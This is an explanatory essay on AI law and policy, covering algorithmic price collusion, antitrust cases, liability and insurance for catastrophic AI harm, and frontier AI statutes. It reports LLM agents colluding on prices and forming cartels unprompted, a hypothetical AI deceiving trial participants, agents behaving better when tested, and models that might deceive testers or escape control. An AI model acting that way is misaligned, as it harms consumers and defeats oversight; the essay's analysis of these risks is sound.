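Suppose two shops sell similar phone cables that cost them $1 each, and about a hundred potential customers come by each day. If each shop charges whatever is best for itself given the other's price, both charge about $1.47 and earn $22.30 a day. If one person owned both shops, each would charge about $1.92 and earn $33.80 a day. But when both charge $1.92, either can earn $41.20 for a day by cutting its price to $1.66 and taking customers from the other.

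Undercutting therefore brings in an extra $7.40. If the other shop responds by returning to $1.47, the first has to follow, and it then earns $11.50 less each day than it would at the high price. Even one day of punishment makes undercutting a mistake, unless the shop values tomorrow's profit much less than today's.

Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next period. Let C be the profit per period at the high price, D the profit from undercutting once, and N the competitive profit. If an undercut leads to competition for ever after, keeping the high price is worth C/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). The high price holds if

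δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

In the example, the right-hand side is 7.40/18.90, or 0.39. A shop that values tomorrow's dollar at 40 cents or more has no reason to undercut the other. The shops don't need to communicate, because each only has to expect the other to react.

### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two programs set prices in a market with these costs and customers. They measured the results as

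Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error that keeps a running estimate of how well each price pays in each situation. They had no instruction to coordinate and no way to communicate except through their prices. Across a wide range of settings, the average Δ was between 70 and 90 per cent.

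The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program typically cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to the old level within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable overall in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, below the level at which the high price can hold, the average Δ fell to 16 per cent. At the original δ, the average was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

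These programs were too slow to worry most regulators. In one typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or more than 2,300 years of daily price changes, although prices started to rise much earlier.

Language models removed this obstacle because they do not need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents in plain words to maximise long-run profit and ran them for 300 periods. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The agents earned close to the monopoly profit when the instructions repeated that profit was important. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

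Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' written plans mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then charged more, by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Its average profit corresponds to a Δ of 43 per cent.

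A seller with honest intentions might not notice any of this. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no.

### How realistic are the experiments?

Most of these experiments used two sellers with identical software in a very simple market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed these conditions one at a time. Two identical, patient agents raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10 per cent when one agent was short-sighted and to 7 per cent when one had less data about its rival. With five sellers it was 3 per cent. However, three sellers raised prices by 36 per cent, and pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

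Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in one market and gave them the cheapest models from four companies.

| Models setting the four prices | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| One of each | 2% |

Mixing models can therefore destroy coordination or strengthen it. The figure for GPT is negative, but the GPT agents' prices drifted above even the monopoly level, so customers paid more than a cartel would have charged while the sellers earned less. Lee also found that Gemini, which did most to keep prices high in mixed markets, earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced slightly below it. A court looking for the seller that raised prices would often find one that had profited little from doing so.

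The way a company sets up its agent matters as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which both sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. In such a market, most older learning programs end up charging close to cost. Language model agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose one price each period. Competition drove prices down when the agents saw a summary of past results and only occasionally updated a set of probabilities for different prices. An auditor who examines only the model and its instructions could miss the effect of these differences in setup.

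These markets are all simulations, without new competitors or customers who haggle. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. They had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted it, and the software was older than language models. The danger is probably greatest in small markets where a few sellers use similar tools, and modest in markets with many sellers.

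### What existing law reached

Antitrust law readily applies to software that carries out an agreement between people. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty to fixing prices. He and his competitors had agreed on what to charge, and he had written code to carry out the agreement.

Agents can also make the agreement themselves. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, although nobody had asked them to. One agent proposed to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". The same message between two sales managers would be powerful evidence of a conspiracy. A court would have to decide whether an agent's messages count as its company's own, and it usually should decide that they do, because the company chose the agent to set its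 prices.

The case of RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, was harder. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024. According to the complaint, which Common Dreams quotes, competing landlords agreed to give RealPage confidential information about their rents, which RealPage used to train and run the software. This theory did not require the landlords to have agreed on any particular rent, because the government could point to their agreements to share data.

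The U.S. Department of Justice and RealPage announced a settlement on 24 November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. The settlement sets separate limits on the data RealPage uses to train its models and the data it uses to recommend a rent, according to Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*. RealPage may train the models only on data at least 12 months old, and the models may not analyse areas smaller than a state, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The company must also redesign features that limited rent decreases. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage may not collect competing landlords' data by telephone or email surveys, or host discussions of pricing strategy among landlords. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance.

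Under the settlement, RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, Newsday reported. The settlement did not end separate lawsuits by state attorneys general or a class action in Tennessee, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*. It also left the main legal question undecided. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project objected that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". That is true if the sellers have agreed to do it, but without an agreement each may lawfully study its rivals' public prices.

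Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several hotels for using pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn, but their case failed for lack of an agreement. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, holding that competitors do not restrain trade merely by buying the same software, at least when they do not pool confidential information through it and remain free to reject its recommendations.

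California amended its own antitrust law to deal with such software. AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", which it defines as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was largely illegal already. It also bars anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing others into adopting its recommended prices. The statute makes lawsuits easier to start, too. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs in federal court have had to allege more than parallel conduct, often before they can see the defendants' documents. Under AB 325, plaintiffs need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

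| How prices become high | Federal antitrust law | California since AB 325 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers agree on prices and software applies them | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Sellers agree to pool confidential data through a vendor | Can be unlawful | Can be unlawful, and easier to challenge |
| A vendor coerces sellers into using its prices | Uncertain without an agreement | Unlawful |
| Sellers use the same software but share no confidential data | Generally lawful | Generally lawful without agreement or coercion |
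| Separate programs learn to match each other | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |

AB 325 uses the word "algorithm", but it comes close to regulating the decision rather than the tool, because its definition would also cover a consultant who did the calculations on paper. New York's 2025 law on housing goes further. Landlords can violate it by knowingly following rent recommendations from software that processes several landlords' data, even without a separate agreement. Neither statute covers two shops whose unconnected AI agents learn to keep prices high.

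In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed identifying collusion by the pricing strategy. Regulators could then ban programs that punish undercutting, and investigators could test for punishment by forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did. But *Learning to Charge More* finds that learning programs can also keep prices high without punishing anyone. In Lee's experiment, once prices had settled, Claude and Gemini agents cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. A ban on punishment would have covered the programs of 2020 but missed much of what their successors do.

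### Precise rules and open standards

Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School set out the general trade-off in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers decide what is forbidden before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves most of that decision to a court afterwards. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work each time someone has to apply it.

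Suppose a precise rule on pricing software costs $5 million to write and $10,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs $500,000 to write and $100,000 to apply. The standard is cheaper for fewer than 50 cases and the rule for more than 50. Kaplow includes legal advice as well as lawsuits in the cost of applying a law, since a company that wants to obey a standard must pay someone to predict what a court will decide.

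Rules are more attractive when AI agents perform the same kind of act millions of times. But lawmakers cannot write a precise rule about conduct nobody has imagined, so they need a standard for it, at least until courts have decided enough cases to turn the standard into something like a rule.

State attorneys general rely on such standards, particularly the bans on unfair or deceptive practices in consumer protection law. PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026) reports that they are increasingly applying these laws to AI, along with statutes on privacy and professional licensing. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised a very low error rate for software that summarises patients' records. In 2025 the lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims, including one that its automated lending decisions produced unfair results. Neither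 company admitted wrongdoing. California is using its unfair competition law against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, argued in September 2026 that AI is not exempt from existing law. Chisholm (2026), whose politics are very different, makes the same point in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, written for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group. Like Dickinson, Chisholm would rather leave new problems to judges deciding real disputes.

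Khan and Chisholm are right that using AI does not excuse a breach, but an act that was lawful for people is not a breach when AI performs it. Chisholm writes that antitrust law forbids price-fixing "whether by handshake or by algorithm". That is true of David Topkins's algorithm, but not of programs that set high prices without any agreement. Chisholm would accept a new law if its supporters name the danger, show why current law falls short and tailor the remedy. Pricing that programs learn independently seems to meet the first two conditions, at least in the laboratory.

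An open standard could fill this gap, but it would give companies less warning of what is banned. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreements. The commission once used it against makers of petrol additives, claiming that practices such as announcing price rises well in advance helped them keep prices uniform without an agreement. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out the commission's order. The judges said the commission had to define what was unfair, so that businesses would have some idea of what was allowed. A company whose pricing agent learned an unexpected strategy would have an even stronger complaint if it learned of the rule only when it was fined.

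Regulators can reduce this unfairness by ordering a company to change its practice and fining it only if it disobeys. They can do less about delay. ProPublica drew attention to RealPage's software in October 2022, and the federal settlement came three years later. In Lee's experiment, the markets with four Claude agents settled on a high price within 10 to 15 periods, which would take less than a day if shops changed their prices every hour.

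### Building the law into the agent

If courts are too slow, developers could try to design AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their users order them to, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry, among other things, about the "AI henchman", an agent that is completely loyal to its user and has no scruples. A human employee may refuse an illegal order or report it, and the law implicitly depends on many people doing so. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and they consider obedience to the law especially important for agents that do government work.

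*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader research field. Besides getting AI systems to follow the content of laws, it proposes applying lawyers' methods of interpretation, so that a system could handle an unclear instruction as a careful judge handles an unclear statute. It also proposes using legal concepts as models for design. For instance, a developer could model an agent's loyalty to its user on a trustee's duties to a beneficiary.

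The developer of a pricing agent might first train it on examples of lawful and unlawful conduct. When the agent drafts a message to a competitor proposing a minimum price, a second model could check the draft against antitrust law and block it. The second model could also refer doubtful cases to the company's lawyers and record each decision.

Such a check could deal with speed because it happens before the act and takes seconds. It could also deal with scale, since a developer that corrects a fault in a model can correct every copy, and no victim has to discover the harm or sue. But if the model misunderstands a statute, every copy will make the same mistake.

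Kolt reports that researchers have already built tests of whether agents commit insider trading, write deceptive marketing or infringe copyright, and that telling an agent to obey the relevant law sometimes helps. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments in which pairs of language models competed over how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, a ban on collusion in the models' instructions did not reduce collusion, but an enforcement system outside the models did. Agents may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

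Kolt suggests that governments could require developers to put legal compliance into the documents that shape their models' behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models does not include obeying the law among its absolute limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that in principle every such document could be made to begin with a common section that overrides the rest, and Kolt thinks the law could supply that section's content.

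### Lawful acts that add up to harm

Kolt's main objection is that an agent could obey every existing law and still do damage. He writes that there may one day be billions of agents making rapid, small decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. Pricing agents already illustrate the problem. An agent that knew antitrust law well would refuse to message a rival to coordinate prices, which is illegal, and would instead raise prices by watching and waiting, which is generally legal. The security researcher Bruce Schneier expects an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" to discover many loopholes, some too complicated for people to notice.

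One response is to train agents to respect the purpose of a law as well as its words. Kolt takes this idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished people who accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct from people who only want to avoid punishment. But even a conscientious agent would struggle to work out what the purpose of antitrust law requires of it. American courts have held that high prices are legal if sellers have not agreed to set them, and a seller's agent that charged less than its rivals for the public's benefit might be failing its owner.

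Kolt answers his own objection by noting that for centuries law has had to control corporations and governments, which can do far more than any individual and can cause harm through many separate decisions. He calls its record mixed. Banking gives some support to the more hopeful view. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Each withdrawal was lawful, but together they brought down the bank. Governments address this danger by insuring deposits and requiring banks to keep enough cash or assets they can sell quickly, not by forbidding withdrawals. The same measures would help if AI agents moved their owners' savings in response to the same news, although the run might take minutes.

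The comparison with corporations is weaker when nobody can trace an AI agent to a company. A corporation has a registered name, assets and employees whom an investigator can question. It also acts slowly enough for some of them to object.

When companies run the pricing agents, British competition law already offers a way to deal with high prices that no one agreed on. British regulators can investigate a whole market and order changes without proving that anyone broke the law. In January 2014 they concluded that the three largest cement producers in Great Britain had been coordinating without an explicit agreement. They ordered the largest to sell a plant, delayed the publication of production data and banned general letters announcing price rises to customers. A regulator with this power could order sellers to give their pricing agents less detail about rivals' prices. Having less detail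 may partly explain why prices fell in some of Bichler and colleagues' experiments. The cement inquiry took two years, so a regulator of pricing agents would need temporary powers to act while it investigated.

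## Harm too large to compensate

British regulators could spend two years on the cement inquiry because customers were losing only money in the meantime. The gravest harms people fear from advanced AI would be much harder to put right. They include cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, help for someone making a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it.

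Decision rules already forbid much of this. Anyone who makes a biological weapon in the United States can go to prison for life, whether or not a chatbot helped. But someone planning mass murder may not fear prison, and a loss of control over an AI system may involve no human criminal. The developer is often better placed to prevent the harm, so it matters a lot whether the prospect of paying damages would make the developer careful.

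### A trillion-dollar harm

A catastrophe is an extreme case of the limited-assets problem in Shavell's care model. Suppose a developer that could pay $100 billion has a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage this year. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected bill is at most $100 million, even if every victim would win in court. If $300 million of extra precautions would remove the risk, taking them would leave society $700 million better off but the developer $200 million worse off.

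Even $100 billion may be more than a developer could pay, because much of an AI company's value consists of profits that investors expect in future, and a catastrophe could wipe those out before any victim reached court. After a large enough disaster, there might be no working courts, or nobody left to bring a claim. The threat of damages gives developers no reason to avoid killing everyone, though they have other reasons to avoid it.

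A court can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity before it causes harm. But somebody has to bring the case, and usually only the developer has the evidence.

### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, tries to solve this problem within liability law. According to a commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, his central idea is that courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, because nobody could enforce a judgment after an actual catastrophe.

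In Weil's example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries but not the risk that a similar system would do something far worse.

Suppose the developer in the trillion-dollar example can expect 100 such near misses for every catastrophe. Because it could never pay $900 billion of the catastrophe's cost, a court would add a hundredth of that, $9 billion, to the damages for each near miss. With a one in ten chance of a near miss each year, the developer expects to pay $900 million a year in punitive damages. Adding the $100 million it already expected to pay for the catastrophe brings the total to $1 billion, the full expected harm, so the developer would now spend the $300 million.

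The method works only if near misses are fairly common. If there were fewer than nine for every catastrophe, the punitive damages for each near miss would exceed the $100 billion the developer can pay. Weil accepts in a LawAI blog post that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. Noema magazine describes how a system that understood its situation might give no warning, serving its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. A developer could also train away the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil would therefore base the damages on how closely the small failures are connected to that risk, but a jury would have great difficulty estimating this.

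*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that such awards would be unprecedented, might violate the constitutional right to due process, and would send developers a very noisy signal. The constitutional objection is serious but not conclusive. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award in a case with only $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in 2007 it barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Weil's catastrophe is hypothetical, so none of its potential victims would have been harmed, and most of them would be outside the lawsuit.

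Weil's method also works only if the victim of a near miss is willing to sue. The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious candidate, but Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI.

Weil's summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, argues that current law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and severely limits punitive damages. He favors strict liability, which he thinks courts or legislatures could introduce. However, a strictly liable developer could still have too few assets to pay for the harm.

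### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance before they train or deploy advanced systems. The required cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the notice for a talk he gave at Harvard (2026). This requirement would make an after-the-fact rule work more like a before-the-fact one, because an insurer that expects to pay will want to inspect the model first and can refuse to cover it.

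There are also limits to what insurers can cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether AI companies could pay damages of about $20 billion, which is 2 per cent of the harm in the example. It suggests that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that sum, but describes risks to humanity's existence as obviously uninsurable on the commercial market.

Nuclear power offers a partial model. American reactor operators must carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a similar system for AI, in which the developer alone would be liable for certain disasters, without proof of fault and up to a fixed limit. Making one party liable would avoid arguments over who is responsible, as in *Mobley*. Even without a fixed limit,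 bankruptcy limits what developers pay, and insurers are more willing to cover a known maximum.

For losses above that limit, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums according to risk. Developers would then pay each year for the risk they create, even if nothing went wrong. The difficulty, as with Shavell's corrective tax, is that an official would have to put a figure on a disaster that has never happened. Even a rough premium might encourage caution if safer developers paid visibly less. But the scheme could not compensate anyone for a disaster that destroyed the government.

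### Why not regulate the model?

If liability cannot make developers careful enough, legislators can impose precautions on them directly, but they then have to decide which developers to cover. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An amendment to the bill added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

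Ball and Ramakrishnan use OpenAI's o1, a model released that same month and trained to reason before answering, to show what can go wrong with such a threshold. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many leading models at mathematics and at coding, a skill that matters for cyberattacks. These models also do better when they have more time to think about a question, and a count of training operations doesn't measure that.

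The count is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. If a model continues to learn after release, its total might never stop rising. A company could also arrange its training to stay just below the threshold. Legislators could use dangerous capabilities as the trigger instead, but then a developer would have a reason not to look for them.

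Rules about how people use AI have a different weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some of the worst traits, such as a tendency to deceive, to arise during training, and customers have little ability to detect them. Other dangers do not involve customers. A foreign government might steal a developer's algorithms, an employee might sabotage its safety systems, or the developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. An ordinary decision rule can punish the thief or the saboteur, but it does not require the developer to guard against them.

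Use rules can also be very burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected someone's access to a job. An employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment because the site's algorithm chose who saw the ad.

### A spending trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company through an entity rule covering its security, staff vetting and internal use of AI as well as its models. In their sample wording, the rule would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to bank regulation, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug stays the same once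 it leaves the factory.

A spending trigger is easier to apply than a compute threshold because accountants already track spending, though they would have to decide which research counts. Such a trigger would have covered OpenAI regardless of o1-mini's size, and it exempts start-ups.

The trigger is least reliable when a dangerous capability becomes cheap. In January 2025, only four months after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reasoned in much the same way and let anyone download it. A group that modifies such a model may spend only a few thousand dollars, which would not bring it near the threshold. An entity rule can therefore influence how a capability first appears, but it has much less effect once others have copied it.

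### What developers must do now

The main laws in force or about to take effect combine these approaches. California's SB 53, the text of which is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

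| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU duties for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who has the most duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
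| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model | The same, plus disclose owners and help pay for the supervising office | Test models, reduce systemic risks and keep models secure |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

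Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which precautions it takes and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Every three months by default, the developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using its models internally. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

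The duties in SB 53 are useful mainly because they produce information. The law sets no maximum level of risk. It requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer can limit what it could violate by committing to little. Even for the smallest of the large developers, the maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from loss of control of a model or from a stolen model, catastrophes, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It would often not cover a break-in that hurts nobody.

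The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out the amended RAISE Act. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, which should help the law keep up with the technology. The act gives victims no new right to sue. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger because it included a ban, missing from the final version, on large developers releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

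The EU's rules are tougher on paper. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data, though some free, open-source models are exempt from part of this. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also meet the requirements in the table. The European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, so it could regulate a small but powerful model. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

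These EU duties generally apply only to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally. SB 53 goes further here, because the framework and regular summaries it requires must cover internal use.

### Could Congress override the states?

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Trump administration has since tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states, a White House framework in March 2026, and a proposed FTC policy statement in July. None of these is a statute,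 so the California law remains in force.

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

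Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee the same day. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that it adds a spending trigger to the compute threshold. A developer would count as large if it had at least $1 billion of AI-related spending over three years and revenue above $50 million. Large developers would need an annual independent audit. Those with more than $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their precautions continuously.

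The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on new findings. This power, which neither state law contains, could stop a dangerous model before it harms anyone. It would work only if the government learned of the danger in time, so it depends on the audits and reports.

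As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. It would leave general laws alone, so Title VII and the states' fraud laws would still apply. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast expects the debate to continue in January under a Democratic House. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

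### The case for stopping harm elsewhere

Opponents of rules for developers have a powerful argument in how easily software spreads. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. No one can recall those copies, and a foreign group need not obey American or European law. An article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum concludes from this that governments should regulate what people do with AI rather than the models.

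Perault also points to the technical protocols behind websites and email, which governments did not regulate. People built on them freely while remaining liable for what they did. A spending trigger exempts small companies, which partly answers his objection that rules for developers favour large ones. But many start-ups build on models that larger companies give away. If new duties make those companies stop publishing weights, the start-ups will suffer even though the duties do not apply to them.

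The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt even very capable tools slowly. They also doubt that a developer can make a model safe in isolation, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether it is for marketing or fraud, whereas an email provider can see suspicious links and large numbers of identical messages.

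Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means strengthening the defences that limit harm whatever its source. They warn that restricting powerful AI to a few hands would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They still favour some duties on developers, such as transparency and whistleblower protection, which SB 53 also requires.

Curl and Rozenshtein describe the same choice as whether to "armor the sheep" or "defang the wolves". They observe that measures become blunter the further they are from the harm. A developer that makes its model refuse every question about software flaws will hinder both criminals and the engineers who fix those flaws.

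Downstream defences can be decision rules. A law could require every company that makes synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify who is buying. It would apply whether the buyer relied on a chatbot, a textbook or their own expertise, and even if the chatbot ran on a foreign or downloaded model. But such defences must be updated regularly. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software missed many versions of toxins that AI had redesigned. After an update, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

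### What each side has to assume

People who favour rules for developers have to assume that dangerous capabilities appear first in a few companies and take a while to spread, and that someone inside or close to those companies can recognise the danger. If a capability is available for free within weeks, precautions at the largest developers achieve little.

The case for resilience holds only if defenders can still stop the harm at some later point and can act as quickly as attackers. It is strong for biological weapons, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and time, but weaker for cyberattacks, because a hospital may take years to replace vulnerable software.

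The two approaches can complement each other. Suppose rules for developers keep a new hacking capability from criminals for a year, and hospitals start repairing their systems at once. If the repairs take nine months, the delay prevents all the attacks the capability would have enabled. If they take three years, the delay only cuts the hospitals' exposure from three years to two. Anthropic tried something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it restricted its Mythos model and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software (Epoch AI, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", June 2026).

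Downstream defences are least convincing for loss of control inside a laboratory. An email filter or a DNA supplier may block one route to harm, but neither can detect that a developer's unreleased model is deceiving the people who test it. Only the developer, or an inspector with access to its systems, has a chance to notice the deception early. This is the best argument for placing duties on a handful of companies, even for someone who expects most AI risks to be manageable elsewhere.
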